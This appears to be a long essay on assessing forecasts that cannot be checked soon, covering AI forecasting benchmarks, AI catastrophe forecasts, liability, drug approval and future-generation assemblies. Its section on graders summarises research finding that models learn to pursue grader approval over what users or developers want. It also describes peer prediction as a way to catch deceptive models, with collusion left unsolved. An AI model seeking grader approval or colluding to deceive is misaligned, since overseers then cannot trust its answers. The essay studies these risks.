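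Questions with known answers are scarce for distant outcomes. To train a model to forecast 25 years ahead, a developer would need thousands of questions that people asked at least 25 years ago, and a model that had learned nothing about the years since. Today's models learn from recent text, so the developer would have to train a new one only on text written by about 2001.

Even over short periods, it is hard to hide the answers from a model. Developers often test a forecaster by asking it about past events as if they were still in the future. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which this goes wrong:

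- **The choice of questions can reveal the answer.** Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have an answer already only if it is "no". In one team's dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another's at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.
- **Search engines use later knowledge.** A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.
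- **Models may know more than their developers state.** OpenAI's GPT-4o normally gave no date for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge extended to that month, it gave the right date, though it may have guessed from earlier news.

Training has a similar problem. A model that has learned who won an election can easily work out who won the primary before it. Ordering the training questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues say it still doesn't reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead.

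### Level with the best humans

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids these leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute expected the models to catch up in November, but by July it could no longer detect a difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. For the top system, Cassi's, the *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that equally good forecasters could easily show a gap that large. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked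 above the superforecasters' median forecast.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although they normally do better in teams. The newest AI systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

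Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten of its best forecasters, the Pros, compete with AI systems on the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team made up of each season's ten best AI forecasters, or bots:

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
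| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. In the two 2026 seasons, the Pros' lead was too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so adding more AI forecasters to an average can make it much worse.

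Good Judgment is right that ForecastBench's human scores are old, but the Metaculus results use recent human scores and support the same conclusion. Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is an open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best humans. In November, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the best specialised systems, according to Alexander.

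### Scoring questions that are still open

Some of ForecastBench's market questions take a long time to resolve. When the test began in 2024, it used proxy scoring for unresolved market questions, comparing forecasts with the latest market price until the outcome was known and then with the outcome.

A model can get a perfect provisional score by copying the market price. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Copying a good market also earns a good score once the outcome is known, so a final score doesn't show whether a model can forecast without a market to copy. Paleka and colleagues warn that claims of matching human performance may therefore be circular.

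The *Financial Times* found signs of this when it compared an AI system with the market on American interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market, and its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that superforecasters did better in September 2025 by keeping their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That is very weak evidence of superior skill, because a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.006 worse.

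No market offers a reliable price for human extinction, so a model that has relied on market prices will need another basis for its forecast.

### An AI forecast of catastrophe

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a weekly set of AI forecasts of events that would kill at least 10% of humanity. Each of four AI models searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO reports the median of their probabilities.

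The institute chooses the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and allows only one from each family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute compares their forecasts with those of its expert panel, which answered similar questions a few months earlier:

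| Catastrophe and forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI, experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| From any cause, experts | not given | 4.2% | 10% |

AIRO put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.01% for the 12 months after its launch. Its longer-range figures imply an average risk of about 0.3% a year between 2031 and 2050, and about half that in the second half of the century.

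AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score on the capabilities index six months later, then estimates the risk if progress is faster or slower than forecast. Assuming faster progress, at the level each model gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, raised the estimated risk by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If these four models also underestimate it, their conditional forecasts imply that their risk estimates are too low.

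The institute's case for taking the forecasts seriously rests mainly on ForecastBench. It argues that AI forecasting may now be the best available because AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters on that benchmark. AI models can also answer hundreds of questions without tiring, and can answer them again every week as the news changes. The institute calls AIRO a supplement to human forecasts, not a replacement.

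### Why a good record may not carry over

AIRO does not use the systems that reached parity. Cassi's system combines several models in a process designed for forecasting, while AIRO chooses general models for their overall ability. If Alexander is right that general models are only about six months behind, the problem is small and will soon disappear.

A larger problem is that scores on ordinary questions hardly reflect how well a system judges small risks. A system that puts a 2% risk at 6% adds only 0.0016 to its expected Brier score, about a tenth of the gap between superforecasters and the best models in April. So a system could overstate every such risk threefold and still rank near the top of the leaderboard. The experts and AIRO also differ by 2% versus 6% on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

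The four models' estimates of that risk also differ, ranging from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, although both are among the most capable models available. The median would fall considerably if the institute replaced two of the models that gave higher estimates with models whose estimates matched Opus 5's, and no outcome could show which choice was right. The four models come from only two companies and were trained on much of the same text, so their median may reflect shared mistakes.

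The models can also read other people's estimates of AI risk during their research. Their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as the expert panel's, so the models clearly aren't just repeating the panel. But the forecasts may draw on other published estimates, in which case they are not independent evidence about the risk.

Paleka and colleagues describe another reason to be careful with leaderboards. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. If one party wins, each event has a 90% chance of happening; if the other wins, each has a 10% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% every time is equally likely to score about 0.09 or about 0.73. His average of 0.41 is much worse, but if many people gamble like this, one of them will probably finish first. AIRO doesn't choose its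 models by forecasting score, so it avoids rewarding gamblers directly. But the parity result comes from the top of a leaderboard, where such luck would be concentrated.

The questions may also be unrepresentative. Forecasting sites favour subjects that competitive forecasters enjoy, and a test can include only questions that resolve before it ends. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that success on such tests carries over to other kinds of forecasting. Forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe is very different from forecasting an interest-rate decision.

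### Looking for contradictions

Some mistakes are visible without waiting for an outcome. A set of probabilities is incoherent if it breaks the rules of probability. For example, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2050 than by 2100, and the probabilities that it will and won't happen must add up to 100%.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued about a century ago that a bettor can exploit anyone who breaks these rules. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in combat at 20% by 2050 but only 15% by 2100. If she believes those numbers, she should be willing to pay 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens by 2050. She should also be willing to sell, for 15 cents, a contract that pays $1 if it happens by 2100. A bettor who takes both deals collects 5 cents at once and can't lose:

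| First use of a nuclear weapon | Bettor pays out | Bettor receives | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| Between 2051 and 2100 | nothing | $1 | $1.05 |
| Not by 2100 | nothing | nothing | $0.05 |

The guaranteed profit from these bets measures how badly the forecasts contradict each other. A researcher can calculate it the same day without placing them, even for questions about 2100.

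Contradictory forecasts also guarantee a worse Brier score than necessary. Suppose a forecaster gives each candidate in a two-candidate race a 60% chance of winning. Her two scores will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whoever wins, but would add up to 0.50 if she lowered both forecasts to 50%. In general, if the two forecasts add up to *s*, moving both by the same amount until they add up to 1 improves the total score by (*s* − 1)²/2, whatever the outcome.

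In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and different colleagues tested whether coherence can serve as an early measure of accuracy. They generated sets of logically related questions, asked AI forecasters for probabilities and calculated how much a bettor could make from the contradictions. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores on questions with known answers. The researchers also released questions that resolve in 2028, so that others can compare coherence with accuracy over a longer period.

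This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that making a forecaster more coherent would make it more accurate. More capable models are likely to be better at both logic and forecasting, which would produce the correlation even if neither skill affected the other. Also, the team had generated some of the questions with known answers from news reports. The later *Pitfalls* paper criticises this method because news reports favour events that happened and because the resulting questions are often too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

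The coherence check also becomes less informative as models improve. De Neufville observes that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. Once every system passes, the check can't show which one to trust.

A coherent forecaster can also be wrong. Someone who is certain that the future will follow the plot of a novel gives 100% to everything in the plot and 0% to everything that contradicts it. No bettor can find a contradiction in her forecasts, but nearly all of them may be false. AIRO's headline figures and the expert panel's both pass the obvious tests of coherence. In both sets, the risks rise with time, and a catastrophe caused by AI is never more likely than one from any cause. Coherence therefore gives no reason to prefer 6% to 2%.

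Rewarding forecasters only for coherence would not encourage them to do research. A forecaster could assume that every risk is 1% a year, calculate all her answers from that and never contradict herself.

Combining forecasts can create contradictions. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three models gives a different one an 80% chance and the other two 10% each. Each model's probabilities add up to 100%, but the median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. An organiser who publishes medians should therefore check that they are consistent, as well as checking each model's forecasts.

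### When a grader replaces the outcome

The same difficulty arises in training AI systems for tasks other than forecasting. A program can check whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and developers can reward the model accordingly. But for a research plan or an argument about the safety of a new technology, the real result may arrive years later, if at all. Developers then reward the model based on the judgment of a person or another AI model.

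Suppose a model can give a correct but unfamiliar answer, which the grader accepts 40% of the time, or a persuasive wrong one, which the grader accepts 70% of the time. If each acceptance earns one point, training favours the wrong answer by 0.3 points on average. A forecaster faces a similar incentive when her score depends on a panel she expects to be mistaken.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested whether training teaches a model to care about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that didn't include safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

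This suggests that a model may learn to seek its grader's approval as well as to do the tasks it is graded on. When the grader can check the answer, doing the task well usually also wins approval, so the difference may not be visible. On a question about 2100, a model that seeks approval has reason to give whatever probability it expects the grader to find sensible. But the result comes from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues had deliberately given the models clear beliefs about what the grader wanted, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use.

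### Peer prediction for language models

Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes peer prediction, which needs no answer key and no grader that can tell who is right.

Each round involves two models that have answered the same question, the source and the target, and a third model, the expert, which may be much weaker than either:

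1. The expert estimates how likely the target was to give the answer it gave.
2. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the same probability again.
3. The source earns the natural logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first.

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92 points. If the estimate falls from 20% to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The models take turns in the roles, and the source's final score is its average over all rounds. The expert's probabilities receive a logarithmic score, which gives it a reason to report them honestly.

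The idea is that an informed answer helps to predict other answers, including mistaken ones. In Qiu and colleagues' example, someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. If all the models give the same empty answer, the expert already expects it, so no model is rewarded. This is an advantage over the original form of peer prediction, which could reward an empty answer more than an honest one.

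Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, but it requires many participants. Suppose one model's probability for an answer is never more than 2.7 times another's, and learning one answer never changes the probability of another by more than the same factor. For a question with four possible answers, the proof then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% confidence that a model can gain at most 0.1 points by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice.

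Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including maths, law and medicine. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In the main experiment, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers. This made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The scores came from four copies of Llama 3.1, one of them instructed to deceive, and a single expert, a model with only 135 million parameters.

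This training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than using an AI grader to judge the answers directly, even when the grader was about 50 times as large as the expert.

In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues compared how well the two methods distinguished honest models from deceptive ones. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5–20 times the grader's size. Peer prediction became better at detecting deception as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. If this holds for more advanced systems, developers could use a weak model they understand well to supervise a strong model they understand less well.

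The results are less encouraging for distant forecasts. Only one of the four copies in the main experiment was instructed to lie, so it was outnumbered. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover only a model that lies while the others are honest, and the researchers describe collusion, where models coordinate their lies, as a difficult problem that needs more research. Copies of the same model may coordinate especially easily because they tend to reason alike.

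Peer prediction also rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even if that belief is false. If all the participants honestly but wrongly expect AI progress to be slow, a report of slow progress will help the expert predict the others' answers, and each model will earn a good score. When Qiu and colleagues applied the training to models that hadn't learned to deceive, it made little difference to their accuracy, so the method can undo a habit of lying without teaching a model anything new.

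Researchers could measure this weakness by applying the method to forecasts that resolve within a few months, including forecasts of AI progress, where errors have often been in the same direction. They could score the forecasts by peer prediction on the day the models make them, then compare those scores with the forecasts' accuracy once the outcomes are known. If models with high peer prediction scores were no more accurate than the others on questions whose outcomes surprised nearly everyone, researchers would have little reason to rely on those scores for forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened.

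## Liability, drug approval and other institutions that judge later

Courts, regulators and legislatures rarely use scoring rules, but they face the same problem when they let people act and then judge the action by its results, or by an early sign of them. If the results come too late, or cost more than anyone can pay, the person acting has little reason to be careful.

### Harm that a firm can't pay for

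A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to estimate that harm and prevent it, but only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a person who can't pay what a court orders "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. She will treat $100,000 of liability the same as $30,000, because she loses everything in both cases.

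Large firms can be judgment-proof too. If a firm worth $100 billion sells a product with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the firm can lose at most what it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That figure would be the same if the possible harm were ten times larger. A safety measure that halves the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.5 billion. If the measure costs $2 billion, the firm would lose money by adopting it.

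Shavell shows that such firms take too little care and take on too many dangerous projects. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability, under which it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose a different measure also halves the risk but costs $0.8 billion. Under strict liability, the measure still saves the firm only $0.5 billion. Under a negligence rule, if courts accept the measure as proper care, it removes the whole $1 billion of expected liability, so the firm will pay for it. But the court has to know what proper care is, which is hard with a new technology. A negligence rule also doesn't discourage firms from taking on too many dangerous projects, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, even if it could afford to.

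### Compulsory insurance

An insurer with enough money can pay for harm that a firm can't. Firms have little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, because they would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for the $70,000 of harm that the injurer could not have paid for itself.

A government can make insurance compulsory. If the $100 billion firm has to buy $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium is $10 billion. The $2 billion safety measure would halve the premium, so the firm now has good reason to adopt it. The insurer also has to forecast the risk, with its own money at stake, before anything has gone wrong.

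This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the measure. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers can't observe care. An insurer can more easily check whether a firm has installed a safety valve than how well it trains its staff. If the premium is the same however careful the firm is, the firm gains nothing by preventing an accident that its policy covers in full, whereas an uninsured firm would have to pay for the accident itself.

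The insurer may also be judgment-proof. If an insurer with $50 billion sells $1 trillion of cover against a 1% risk, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the insurer expects to lose only $0.5 billion. It can therefore charge far less than $10 billion and still make a profit. A regulator would have to require large reserves, and no insurer has enough to cover $10 trillion. The regulator could instead require firms to hold enough assets themselves, but Shavell notes that this excludes some people whose activities would do more good than harm.

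### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. When an AI system causes a smaller harm, he would have the court add punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's losses) for the larger disaster the company risked.

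The calculation resembles the one for random checks, where a client who checks only some forecasts multiplies the payment. Suppose releasing a system has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The firm could pay only $100 billion of that, so the expected harm it could not pay for is $9.9 billion. If there is also a 50% chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, the court should add $9.9 billion / 0.5, or $19.8 billion, to the damages in that lawsuit, so that the firm's expected payments cover the whole risk.

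But at the 1% risk in the earlier example, the court would have to add $198 billion, nearly twice what the firm is worth. Weil's proposal greatly extends liability but doesn't remove the limit. It also depends on a smaller accident happening first. If the chance of one were 5% instead of 50%, the court would have to add $198 billion even at the 0.1% risk.

American courts can't do this under current law. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, that victims have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages. He would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as courts already do to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. By February 2026 he was also proposing compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating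 Catastrophic AI Risk*.

One objection is that companies would prevent the small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk alone. Imagine that the firm facing $19.8 billion in punitive damages can add a cheap filter or redesign its system:

| Option | Cost | Chance of smaller accident | Chance of catastrophe | Damages avoided, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | nothing | 50% | 0.1% | nothing |
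| Filter | $0.1 billion | 5% | 0.1% | $8.9 billion |
| Redesign | $3 billion | 25% | 0.05% | $5.0 billion |

The redesign would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from a catastrophe, but the firm will choose the filter. Once it has the filter, adding the redesign would save the firm only about $0.5 billion more. The filter would also prevent accidents that might have warned the public.

Weil accepts that this is a danger. In a reply to a comment on his summary, he says that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A firm would then pay little in punitive damages for an accident that a filter could have stopped, but a lot for one caused by a flaw that could also cause a disaster.

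That is sensible in principle, but it requires the court to know how the two risks are linked. Nora and Omar disagreed about this kind of question, and no early result could settle it. The court also needs a probability for the catastrophe. The estimates for 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's AI models are three times as high as its expert panel's, so punitive damages based on the models' estimates would also be three times as high. Ordinarily, a court can wait for the harm and then measure it, so nobody in government has to forecast anything, but Weil's proposal loses much of that advantage.

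Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI directly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that AI companies create risks for other people. His case is strong for accidents that a company can pay for. But for a catastrophe, a court setting punitive damages would need much the same forecast as a regulator setting safety rules, and neither could check it.

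### Drugs approved on an early measure

In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, which lets it approve drugs on early evidence and check the results later. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease after showing that it improves a surrogate measure, such as the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

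Unlike a forecast about 2100, each of these decisions can be checked within a few years, but the checks often come late. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined 177 trials that the FDA had required for approvals between 2012 and 2021. The median deadline was 3.5 years after approval. Of the 100 trials that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021, 54 were late. These included 39 of the 84 cancer trials and 15 of the 16 trials for other diseases.

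Half of the late trials had satisfied the FDA by then, typically a year after the deadline. But *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general, identified four drugs whose trials were five to nearly 12 years overdue. It estimated that public insurance programmes had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

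A company can profit from delaying a drug's trial because the drug stays on sale until the trial fails. If the drug earns $300 million a year and the company thinks the trial has a 40% chance of failing, each year of delay earns it an extra $120 million on average. If the trial would have succeeded, the company loses little by waiting. Deshmukh and colleagues found that companies faced few consequences for being late.

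Delay is also a warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to reach it soonest. Companies may report good results quickly and delay bad ones, or small benefits may take longer to detect. In either case, anyone who judges the programme by its completed trials will overrate it.

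### How often the drugs worked

Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each for more than five years. These were the results, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) and RAPS's *Study* (2024):

| Result | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Made permanent, with longer survival or better quality of life | 20 |
| Made permanent without either | 9 |
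| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Trials still running after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

The nine approvals that the FDA made permanent are more troubling than the ten it withdrew, because no trial had shown that the patients lived longer or better. In the ten withdrawals, the check worked, though slowly.

This can happen because the second test often also uses a surrogate. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite research that found this in more than half of accelerated approvals. If a drug shrinks tumours in one trial and delays their growth in another, the second result adds evidence that the drug affects tumours, but patients may still die as soon as they would have without it.

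Naci and colleagues also estimated the value of early access. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, received cancer drugs under accelerated approval. About 17% took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew, and 45% took drugs that extended survival. Together, the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. But three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain.

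If the FDA had waited for better evidence, patients would have lost tens of thousands of years of life, with most of the loss among those who took those three drugs. So the fact that many of the drugs didn't work doesn't make accelerated approval a failure. The FDA could have insisted on faster trials and still kept nearly all of that benefit.

### The 2022 reform

Before December 2022, the FDA could say that a drug's confirmatory trial should be under way before approval, but if the drug met the other criteria and its trial wasn't under way, "we couldn't say no", according to an official quoted in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval*. Congress then changed the law. FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains that the agency can now require a trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and can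 set enrolment targets and milestones. Companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug that fails.

The timing of this requirement matters because a company that delays the trial loses sales before approval but may benefit from delay afterwards. Patients also have less reason to join a trial, where they might get the older treatment, once they can get the new drug from their doctor.

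Early signs are good. Of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory trials at least under way, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. But a trial that starts on time can still finish late, and because the typical deadline is 3.5 years, many of the trials for the 2023 drugs have only recently come due. Withdrawals were already getting faster before the reform, with the time to withdrawal falling from 9.9 to 3.6 years among the approvals that Liu and colleagues followed.

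The reform also cannot stop the FDA from misjudging the early evidence. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 approvals and criticised three, which the FDA had granted despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of the three drugs are now off the market.

### Officials who answer to later judges

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by John and MacAskill, suggests several ways to make officials accountable to future people, who can't vote them out of office. One is a posterity impact statement, in which legislators would publish a bill's expected long-term effects. A stronger version would require them to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The premium would be only as accurate as the forecast used to set it.

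A more radical proposal is to create a second legislative chamber for future generations and tie its members' pensions to how their decisions turn out decades later. The pensions could depend on agreed measures, or the chamber's later members could set them. In the second case, John and MacAskill expect each chamber to judge its predecessors carefully because its own successors will judge how well it did so.

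Tyler John makes a detailed proposal in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. The government would choose an assembly of 100 to 600 citizens by lot, for terms of three to five years. Thirty years later, a second assembly would study the records and decide the first assembly's bonuses. The second assembly's members would in turn receive bonuses for their own policies and for the fairness of their judgments.

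If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, the scheme depends on that assembly being fair without any reward, as juries generally are. If nobody knows, each assembly can expect a successor. In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann proves that honest judging can then continue indefinitely if members care enough about their own future bonus relative to the pleasure of being generous to their predecessors.

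This is a demanding requirement. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar in 30 years is worth 23 cents today. If a member has an 80% chance of living to collect it and the scheme has an 80% chance of surviving, the dollar is worth about 15 cents. If she gets less than 15 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar she gives her predecessors, a bonus as large as theirs can keep her honest. If she gets 20 cents' worth, her bonus has to be at least 35% larger than theirs, and each later bonus has to grow by at least as much again, so the scheme soon becomes unaffordable.

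### Does the chain ever touch the truth?

Siegmann's proof shows that honest judging is possible but doesn't guarantee it. John acknowledges that successive assemblies could instead pay every bonus regardless of performance, each expecting the next to do the same. This resembles the uninformative equilibrium in a self-resolving market. John thinks this outcome is unlikely because members will want to do their job and voters would abolish a corrupt assembly. The second reason is weakened by its reliance on the same short-sighted voters that the assembly is supposed to correct.

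But the chain has a great advantage over a self-resolving market because events happen between one judgment and the next. After thirty years, an assembly can see whether a pension fund has run out or how much carbon dioxide is in the air. For slow, visible problems like these, each assembly judges its predecessors partly against facts.

Thirty years without a rare catastrophe is weak evidence that an assembly managed the risk well. If a careless assembly lets the yearly risk of a disaster double from 0.1% to 0.2%, there is still a 94% chance that none occurs in the thirty years before its successors decide on its bonus. If the disaster kills everyone, no later assembly will exist to withhold it.

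Later judges could instead ask whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. John sees advantages in both approaches and doesn't choose between them. Judging by what people knew is fairer to an unlucky assembly, but it means members have to predict what later experts will think, with the problems that brings. One measure John suggests for the assemblies is the level of existential risk "as reported in prediction markets", but those markets also have no outcome to pay out on.

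The chain also weakens with length. Effects 300 years away reach today's assembly only through ten successive judgments. If each assembly has an 80% chance of passing on its successors' verdict faithfully, the chance that all ten do is 11%. Over 1,000 years, the chance falls below 0.1%, and it would be only about 18% even if each assembly were 95% reliable. John hopes the scheme could extend officials' horizons to between 100 and 1,000 years, and thinks it very unlikely to extend them to a million. The lower end of that range seems much more plausible, if the scheme works at all.

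No government has tried anything like it. The nearest precedents were short-lived. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill think these offices were too powerful to survive a change of government. John would therefore give his assembly mostly advisory powers, which makes it more likely to last but less likely to influence policy.

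### Judging how people decide

People can judge how someone reached a decision even when they can't judge the result. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, which considers only results. Courts use it when they ask whether a firm took proper care, and the FDA uses it when it sets an enrolment target for a trial.

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes "accountability ping-pong", in which politicians blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat and later for raising a false alarm. The agencies respond by adopting procedures that look like reform. Tetlock and Mellers recommend measuring the accuracy of the agencies' forecasts instead, but that works only for forecasts that can soon be checked.

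Earlier laboratory studies had mostly favoured process accountability, which means judging people on their methods, but the experimenters in those studies knew the right answers and the best way to reach them. Tetlock's team ran a more realistic test in the IARPA forecasting tournament of 2014–15, with 1,850 people and 137 questions about world events. Participants all received the same training in good forecasting, and the team then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on their methods, or equally on both.

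Half of the score for methods came from things the researchers could count, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the explanations were. These were the results (the Brier scores are for each group's average forecast, halved to match the modern scale):

| Judged on | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast after an explanation |
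|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Methods | 0.165 | 10.6% |
| Nothing | 0.205 | not measured |

People judged on accuracy made the best forecasts, and their lead over those judged on methods grew during the ten months. People judged on methods wrote more persuasive explanations. But when readers changed their forecasts, the average improvement was the same whichever group had written the explanation.

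Nobody can choose the first row for a question about 2100, so the gap between the last two rows matters most. It suggests that judging people on their methods is considerably better than not judging them at all. But this is also the least reliable comparison in the experiment, because the researchers recruited the last group separately instead of assigning it at random from the same pool, and gave its members no training. The training made no significant difference in a side test, but people who join after reading about a tournament in the news may differ in other ways.

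Process accountability also had an advantage in this test that it would lack on a distant question. The researchers had three years of resolved forecasts, so they knew which habits went with accuracy and could count those. No such record exists for forecasts of extinction, so anyone writing rules for them would have to use habits that work over a few months and hope that they also work over decades.

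### What a rule can check

On the day of the forecast, an inspector can check whether a forecaster wrote down a probability before learning what others thought, looked up how often similar events had happened, recorded her reasons and answered the main objections. The inspector can also check whether her probabilities contradict one another and whether anyone with a financial interest edited the report. These checks catch laziness and some kinds of dishonesty, but two forecasters can pass all of them even if one puts a risk at 0.2% and the other puts the same risk at 2%.

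Process rules become less useful as people learn to satisfy them without doing the work behind them. If careful forecasters include five links in an explanation and careless ones include one, the number of links is a sign of care. It stops being one once links earn points, because a careless forecaster can add four more in two minutes. Tetlock's team made this kind of gaming harder by not telling participants exactly which habits it was counting, but a court or regulator can't fairly punish people for breaking a secret rule.

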